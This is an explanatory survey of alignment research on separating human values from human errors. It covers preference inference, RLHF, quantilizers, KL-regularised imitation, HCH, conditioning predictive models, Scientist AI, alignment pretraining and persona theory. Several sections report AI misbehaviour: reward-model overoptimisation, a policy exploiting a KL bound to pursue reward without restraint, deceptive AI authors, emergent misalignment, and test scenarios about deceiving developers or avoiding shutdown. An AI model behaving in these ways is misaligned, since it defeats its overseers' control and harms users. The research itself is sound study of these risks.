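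## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

Software can't check whether a plan serves what somebody wants the way it can check a proof. To serve people better than they serve themselves, an AI would have to adopt their aims without copying their errors, and their behavior reflects both. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still fail to identify what they value, and an assistant that acted on those predictions would keep buying cigarettes for them.

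Linguists face the same problem in separating competence (what speakers know about their language) from performance (what they actually say). A smoker who regrets a cigarette is much like a speaker who would correct a slip of grammar. Some philosophers and psychologists think moral judgment resembles grammar in this respect.

### Moral grammar

According to Prochnicki's *O strukturze intuicji normatywnych*, the philosopher John Rawls compared a person's sense of justice to their sense of which sentences in their native language are correct, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The study of morality would then need theories as elaborate as those of linguistics.

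Mikhail developed this idea in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He hypothesizes that people are born with a moral grammar that makes them analyze actions in moral terms as unconsciously as they analyze speech. For example, many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push someone in front of it to save the same five. They often struggle to state a rule that separates the two cases. On this view, a person's moral competence consists of the unstated rules, and a hasty or biased verdict is like a slip of the tongue.

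Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, compared four models of moral judgment using a very large web survey and data from patients with brain damage. They concluded that at least some forms of moral judgment are universal and depend on principles that people cannot consciously access. This conclusion falls well short of a complete moral grammar. A commentary on their work, *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, calls the research worthwhile and says that even a weak analogy could lead researchers to new questions.

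The main objection is that there may be no single moral competence behind people's varied judgments. Two English speakers who disagree about whether "The team are winning" is grammatical can each be right about their own dialect, but people who disagree about eating meat usually think that at least one of them is mistaken. One person's judgments also vary. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. These differences could be mistakes by someone with a stable view, or the person may have no stable view.

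A community can hardly be wrong about its own grammar, but it can be wrong about morality, as communities that accepted slavery were. A linguist drops a proposed rule of grammar if it contradicts what speakers firmly accept. When a moral principle conflicts with a moral judgment, however, a person may keep the principle and change the judgment. Removing rare answers from a community's text can therefore recover its grammar, but doing the same with its moral judgments yields only the majority's opinion.

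### Perfect prediction and its limit

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined the problem in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The post discusses a plan for an AI to observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and act on them. To isolate the difficulty, Christiano imagined a computer with unlimited processing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and Christiano considered even this version of the problem wide open.

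The table already predicts the person perfectly, so an AI that acts on it will imitate the person exactly. To do better than the person, the AI needs a model of their mistakes that determines which parts of their behavior to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Ordinary training cannot supply it, because training rewards accurate prediction, and labeling an action a mistake rather than a preference doesn't change the predictions.

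Sampling at a low temperature can make an imitator better than its demonstrators, but it also relies on an error model, which assumes that whatever people seldom do is a mistake. This assumption works for slips in grammar but fails when the mistake is what people usually do. If a smoker lights a cigarette every day and tries to quit once a year, a low temperature removes the attempts to quit.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. He thinks that, on a principled account, the brain would most likely turn out to optimize something like reproductive success, which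 is not what people mean by their values.

### Why behavior fits any goal

Mindermann and Armstrong turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. Let π stand for the behavior, meaning what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows π has to find a pair for which

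p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Take a chess player who loses every game. Suppose that in some position the player passes over a winning move and makes a losing one. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of the winning move | Value of the losing move | How the player chooses |
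|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win but plays terribly | 1 | −1 | Picks the lowest value |
| Wants to lose and plays perfectly | −1 | 1 | Picks the highest value |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks the losing move out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same move in every such position, so watching more games cannot show which is right. But an assistant that takes over the player's pieces should try to win under the first explanation and to lose under the second. Asking the player does not resolve this either, because π includes everything the player says, and someone who wants to lose may also want opponents to believe the games are real.

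A chess player who never makes a good move could still want to win, because they might have misunderstood the rules and believe that the side whose king is checkmated wins. Concluding that the player is losing on purpose assumes that bad players make random errors, so that even a terrible player would sometimes make a good move by chance.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this does not help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

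1. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for any pair that fits is also, with a small addition, a program for π. No such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for π into a complete but absurd explanation. For example, one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes every action perfectly rational.
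3. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A person's goals and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this makes it longer than the absurd explanations, but they offer this part as a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but they would already have to know that explanation.

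Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

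### Assuming a particular bias

Such assumptions can come from psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a program that models people as impatient in a specific way, called hyperbolic discounting. In one version, a person divides the value of something d days away by 1 + d. They prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

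The program compares many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience to find which best explain a set of actions. In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, reaching the cafe by a long route that avoided a donut store. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and had twice given in to temptation. A version that left out impatience inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

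Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. The program also assumes that what a person wants from a distance is their real preference and that the pull of a nearby donut is the bias. Many people would agree, but the observations do not establish this.

Other researchers assume different limitations. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning only part of the way ahead and replanning as they go, which lets a program infer their goals even from plans that fail. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior does not reveal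 the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which does reveal it.

An AI that makes the wrong assumption about a person's biases can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an AI that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

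### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated twelve types of people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some types were optimal, others were impatient, shortsighted, or wrong about the risks, and half of the types also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how each type turned goals into moves, and the researchers used it to infer goals from moves. They then measured how much reward an AI would earn for the person by pursuing the inferred goals.

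| What the program assumed about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | 67% |
| Tends to choose better actions, with random errors | 80% |
| Has unknown biases, but the goals in 7,000 other tasks are known | 90% |
| Has unknown biases, but is close to optimal | 86% |
| Has unknown biases, with no further assumption | 3% |

The program that made no further assumption predicted best what people would do. For an optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, while the others predicted at most 64%. But it was nearly useless for finding out what people wanted, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

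The two successful versions depended on conditions that may not hold outside a simulation. Nobody has a list of 7,000 situations in which a person's true goals are known, and people may be far from optimal in the situations where they most need assistance. Each simulated person also had the same bias in every task, but real people's biases may vary between tasks. The neural network was also imprecise. When the simulated person was optimal, the goals inferred with an exact planning method earned 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for those inferred with the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, programs will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

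### Using what people say about their mistakes

The smoker could tell the assistant that smoking is a mistake. The theorem still applies, because the statement is one more piece of behavior, but it suggests a plausible normative assumption that what people say on reflection should be given more weight than what they do on impulse.

Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that an AI can simply adopt a person's own account of their mistakes. People have blind spots about their own biases. Their views of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and can change during a conversation. In a 1974 study they cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was the rational one. The participants disagreed, and some reversed their position after hearing an argument for the other side. If an AI had asked those people which answer was a mistake, it would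 have recorded one answer before the argument and a different one after it.

A pretrained language model could be another source of assumptions about human error. Its training text contains diaries, apologies and advice columns in which people describe what they regret and what they think others are doing wrong. A model that predicts such text well can probably predict that most readers would call the smoker's habit the mistake and the wish to quit the real preference. A developer who relied on these predictions would still be choosing to treat common opinion as correct. If a community shares a mistaken idea of what is good for people, the model would learn that idea too.

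### Ratings compared with demonstrations

A simpler way to learn what people value is to ask them to judge finished work. This assumes that people make fewer mistakes when judging work than when doing it themselves. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries.

1. They trained pretrained models to imitate the authors' summaries.
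2. They showed paid labelers pairs of summaries and asked which was better, collecting about 65,000 comparisons.
3. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices.
4. They used reinforcement learning to make the first model write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator's output.

Labelers then compared the results with the summaries that the Reddit authors had written.

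| Model | How often labelers preferred its summary to the human one |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, about 13 billion weights | 43% |
| Trained on comparisons, 1.3 billion weights | 61% |
| Trained on comparisons, 6.7 billion weights | about 70% |
| The same, adjusted for the length of the summaries | about 65% |

The researchers sampled from all the models at temperature 0, so the imitator had the benefit of denoising. It still did worse than the people it had learned from, while a model a tenth of its size did better than those people after training on comparisons.

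Cunningham warns that this is not quite a like-for-like comparison, because the labelers had explicit criteria and, as far as he can tell, the people who wrote the summaries had no incentive to meet them. A Reddit user summarizing a post may be trying to amuse readers, while the labelers were checking for accuracy and coverage. The experiment shows that comparisons can move a model beyond this particular set of demonstrations, but not that the model writes better summaries than people who are trying to satisfy the same criteria.

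It also leaves open how well imitation would do with better examples. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate. On news articles, a model called T5 did score higher than the human summaries it had learned from, averaging 5.92 on a seven-point quality scale, compared with 5.54 for the human summaries, at almost the same length. But those summaries were poor demonstrations because they came from highlights on news sites. Some omitted key points, and some included facts missing from the article. Labelers even preferred the article's first three sentences to these summaries.

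People can often recognize better work than they can produce, so ratings can add something to demonstrations. Cunningham compares this to memory, since people are better at recognizing a word they have seen than at recalling it. The summarization data indicate more directly that how likely people are to write something is a poor guide to how much they would like it. When labelers compared two summaries by a model trained on comparisons, their choice matched the summary to which the imitators assigned a higher probability at most half the time. It matched the summary that the larger reward model scored higher 62% of the time.

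Written criticism can also help separate what people value from the mistakes they make. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revised its summaries in response to 100 human comments and was then trained on the revisions. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries. Because people commented on the model's mistakes rather than their own, they did not need to recognize their own biases.

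### Errors that raters share

Ratings reduce the influence of mistakes people make when they produce something, but they introduce mistakes people make when they judge it. Some of these errors in judgment differ from person to person, so they will average out when several people's ratings are combined. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

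Averaging does not remove errors the labelers share. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the resulting model wrote summaries that they rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. For the Reddit experiment, the team therefore trained its labelers to agree with the researchers and kept checking that they did. This replaced the labelers' shared preferences with those of the researchers, which might contain different errors.

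The reward model adds mistakes of its own. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The reward model sometimes even scored a post's title written twice above the title written once. Reinforcement learning steers a model toward outputs that the reward model overrates. As Stiennon and colleagues trained models harder against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher predicted scores went with lower ratings from people.

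People can notice this decline in summaries by comparing them with the original posts, but they can't check a city plan this way when its effects will take decades to appear. If all the raters overlook the same flaw in such a plan, training on their ratings will teach the model that the flaw does not matter.

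## Proposals to make AI safe by having it imitate people

Training on ratings can pass on the errors that raters share, so some researchers have proposed that an AI should instead do what some human, real or idealized, would do in its place. This standard is called an imitation-based alignment target. Its main attraction is that nobody has to write down everything people care about. A decent accountant asked to raise a company's profits won't defraud its customers, even if the instructions never mention fraud. A system that does only what this accountant might do won't commit fraud either, but it will also miss whatever the accountant misses. The proposals differ in whom the AI imitates and how far it may go beyond that person.

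### Choosing among the best human-like actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise between imitating people and pursuing a goal, called a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarized it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

1. It starts from the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
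2. It ranks them by a score that roughly measures what the designers want.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction, q, of this distribution.

If q is 100%, the quantilizer imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action a person might conceivably take.

Suppose that one human action in 1,000 is a disaster, and that q is 1%. Out of 100,000 human actions, 100 are disasters and 1,000 are in the top 1%. In the worst case, the score overrates disasters enough to put all 100 in the top 1,000, and the quantilizer picks a disaster 10% of the time. If disasters scored no better than other actions, only about one would be in the top 1,000, and the risk would stay at 0.1%. In general, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most the human level divided by q.

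| q | Typical choice | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | An ordinary human action | 0.1% |
| 10% | One of the best in 10 | 1% |
| 1% | One of the best in 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | One of the best in 1,000 | 100% |

Making the quantilizer more selective therefore helps it outscore the demonstrator but weakens its guarantee, and at 0.1% no guarantee is left.

MIRI gives the example of an AI meant to reduce cancer rates. A system that maximizes its score might spread another fatal disease so that fewer people develop cancer. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this, because people hardly ever would. But Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In the example above, ten independent choices with a 10% risk each give a 65% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1% for a person making ten choices.

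*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on effects the score doesn't measure. Suppose the unmeasured effects of human actions average out to zero because rare great benefits offset rare great harms. A quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits, so the human average is a poor guide to the quantilizer's. The guarantee holds only if the size of the unmeasured benefits is limited.

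Carey also compared quantilizers with plain imitators and with systems that maximized a flawed score, using three tasks. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 human attempts did much better than a system that imitated all of them. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated ideal quantilizers, so the pinball result does not refute the theory.

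*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimizes will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts harmless planning as much as harmful planning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the more basic problem of where a trusted heap would come from. A model trained on human behavior is an obvious candidate, but it only approximates the people it learned from.

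### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers already use a looser form of this idea. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving too far from an imitator, as OpenAI did in its work on summaries. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the imitator. If the new model always does something that the imitator would do one time in 1,000, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

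Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty can fail even if the people being imitated are completely trustworthy. Suppose these people would never take some action. A limited number of examples can't establish this, so an imitator trained on them might give the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for taking the action would be infinite if it were measured against the people themselves, but it is only 6.9 when measured against the imitator.

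Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives more weight to simpler ones.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data. Construct a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and after that predicts whatever earns the most reward.
2. The event has never happened, so the data fit both versions equally well. The variant has less weight only because its description is longer. If it takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the original's weight.
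3. A system that waits for the event and then pursues reward without restraint therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it continues.

More data barely helps, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened, and the complexity of the simplest such event increases extremely slowly as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

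The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open base model. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation. A second system, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's side and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral. They limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation.

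With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. The first few empty replies used up much of the limit, but later ones used little of it, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty replies after several in a row. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this less consistently. That limit permits behavior that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared the original model's teaching with that of the system with the limit of 20, it chose the original model's 89% of the time.

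The result was unhelpful but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the failure in full. Their experiment also did not test the claim that strategies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple.

Low-temperature sampling departs from human behavior in a similar way. If a model makes ten choices and gives the likeliest option a probability of 50% each time, sampling near temperature 0 always produces a sequence that people would produce about once in 1,000 times. This is an improvement if each choice avoids a mistake. But a series of ordinary choices can add up to something hardly anyone would do, so a model sampled this way is not necessarily as safe as the people it imitates.

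### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had earlier designed a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps several plausible hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose it has to deal with an unusual invoice:

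| | Pay it | Query it | Override the spending limit | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Hypothesis C | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

If the imitator's remaining hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that if you cube the imitator's probability of asking for help at each step, the sum of the cubes over all time is finite. Its requests must therefore become rare, and it can't, for example, keep asking for help 10% of the time forever.

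Cohen and colleagues prove that a system that stays close to this cautious imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. They summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. They expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. The rule excludes only what the demonstrator would never do, so if the demonstrator sometimes lies, the system may lie too.

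### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano proposed imitating an idealized person instead of a real one. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore pass parts of a hard question to copies of himself, who can do the same with their own questions. Christiano calls the process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

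This could produce much better answers than Hugh could alone. If Hugh and each copy work for an hour and consult ten others, then after three rounds of delegation the answer draws on 1,111 hours of work, though no copy has to do anything that Hugh couldn't do in an hour.

Christiano considered HCH his best way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. It defines the right answer as whatever Hugh would conclude with all this help, which avoids having to decide which parts of his behavior are mistakes. That definition is itself a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be unavoidable. Delegation can correct errors caused by haste or lack of time. But every copy is the same person, so all 1,111 share any prejudice or false belief that Hugh never thinks to question.

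A real version would have to use a model's predictions of what Hugh would say, so it could not be more capable than that model, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between safety and usefulness, because the more guarded Hugh is, the less the system can do. A commenter on the post pointed out that the circular definition may have many solutions, some strange. For instance, if Hugh always repeated the machine's answer, any answer would satisfy the definition. Limiting the number of rounds solves this problem but limits how much help Hugh can get.

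### Asking a predictor for better work than people have done

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest using a language model to predict texts that do not exist yet. They compare the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world. The prompt supplies what the camera has recorded so far, and the model predicts what it will record next. For example, the prompt could show a researcher starting a project, and the model could predict the results a year later. The output might go beyond anything people have written and still be what a person would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model.

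The main danger is that the most likely author of such work may be an AI. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of research papers. If an AI is ten times as likely as a person to produce a paper as good as the one requested, the chance that the author is an AI is about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the chance is 91%. Asking for slightly better work than people produce is therefore much safer than asking for vastly better work. Since the mathematical results of 2026, a proof of a famous open problem has been evidence of an AI author. The AI author may be harmless, but if it is deceptive, a model that accurately predicts its writing will produce deceptive text.

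Stating in the prompt that a person wrote the paper doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt only gives the model the words of a text, and some texts have false bylines. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that details such as a web address would help, though people can fake those too.

Another objection is that a strong predictor need not think like the people it predicts, particularly as prediction can require skills that writing does not. A model that only predicts text may also behave the same as one that pursues some other goal and predicts well for the time being. Hubinger and colleagues list both possibilities, and a third in which the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. They reply that accurate prediction is an unusually simple goal, so training is more likely to produce a system that really has this goal than it would be with a more complicated one. This argument is about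 likelihood and cannot show what is happening inside a particular model. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether a model can still be described as a predictor after reinforcement learning on human ratings.

### Predicting what is true instead of what people write

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to avoid imitating people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. It could help researchers, or check other AI systems' plans and block any that are dangerous. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, contrasts it with today's assistants, which developers train to please users. That training can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended.

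Scientist AI would still learn from human text, but it would treat that text as evidence, not as an example to follow. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes rewriting the training data so that verified facts and people's claims have different formats. In the earlier example of a battle that a film set in the wrong year, Scientist AI would ideally give a high probability to "this writer says the battle took place in that year" and a low one to "the battle took place in that year".

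Its accuracy would not be limited to the human level, because it would be judged against the truth rather than against what a person would say. But nobody can label most disputed claims as true or false, so the system has to infer the truth from facts that people have verified. Bengio accepts that the system may fail to reveal something it knows, but argues that it will not lie and that people can trust it when it is highly confident.

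Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish between predicting agents honestly and being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. An election forecaster may correctly predict that a forecast will discourage some voters, but a forecaster who changes the numbers to discourage them is trying to influence the election. Scientist AI should be able to predict people's deception, and even the effects of its own predictions, without choosing predictions for their effects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

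Bengio argues that a predictor with goals of its own is unlikely to arise by accident, because such predictors are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. This argument is reassuring only if training does not favor predictors with goals. The proposal also does not settle what people should value. A system that blocks harmful plans needs a definition of harm, and whoever writes that definition has to decide which human judgments to trust.

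Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics doubt the design would work as well in practice and think it may come too late to matter. The most obvious objection was that companies want AI systems that act, and the original proposal did not provide them. Bengio now believes the same honest predictor could be the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

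### Pretraining text about AI

Human text records deceit and cruelty as well as decency, and it includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. A model that learns to continue such text might expect an AI assistant to behave badly and then behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI.

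One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from the same text after the researchers removed about 9% of it because it mentioned AI or hostile non-human characters. The other two learned from ordinary web text with about 1% artificial documents added, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these questions and held back the rest. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

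| Pretraining text | Questions behind the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI thus made the models' choices worse, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining also ended up better than the ordinary one, but adding such documents only late in training caused lasting harm.

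The researchers controlled the text, so this is good evidence that the text caused the differences. But the test measures which of two options a small model picks, not what a capable agent would do over a long task. The researchers trained each model only once, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on checked answers. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in general.

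### Post-training as the choice of a character

*The persona selection model*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic researchers, offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. It starts from the view that a base model simulates characters, or personas, some of which are AI systems. On this view, post-training works like evidence about which character the assistant is. Each training example makes characters who would respond that way more likely and others less likely, as a spelling mistake makes it more likely that a writer is careless.

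This would explain some surprising experimental results. In unrelated conversations, models trained to insert security flaws into code expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, because writing it then no longer indicated malice. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38.

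Studies of models' internal activity also provide some evidence. Anthropic cites a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature linked to emergent misalignment. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it changed how badly the model behaved. Another study found that the direction in a model's internal activity that represents the assistant already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

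If this account is right, post-training can make a decent character the default, but the model can still produce the other characters. The assistant may also draw on bad examples of AI. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about its "secret goal", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that post-training had rewarded that goal.

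One commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory would have seemed confirmed even if the models had stayed friendly. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked malicious, with flaws inserted for no apparent reason, and that the result with bird names would be hard to explain away. The commenter conceded that the bird example was harder to dismiss, but still disagreed about the code and asked for predictions made in advance. The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because it was designed to check whether text about AI would change how models behave.

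The post does not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without imitating anyone, as AlphaZero's self-play showed. Anthropic's researchers expect much more post-training to create more opportunities for this. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could later. Another commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the assistant's character gradually, until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text.
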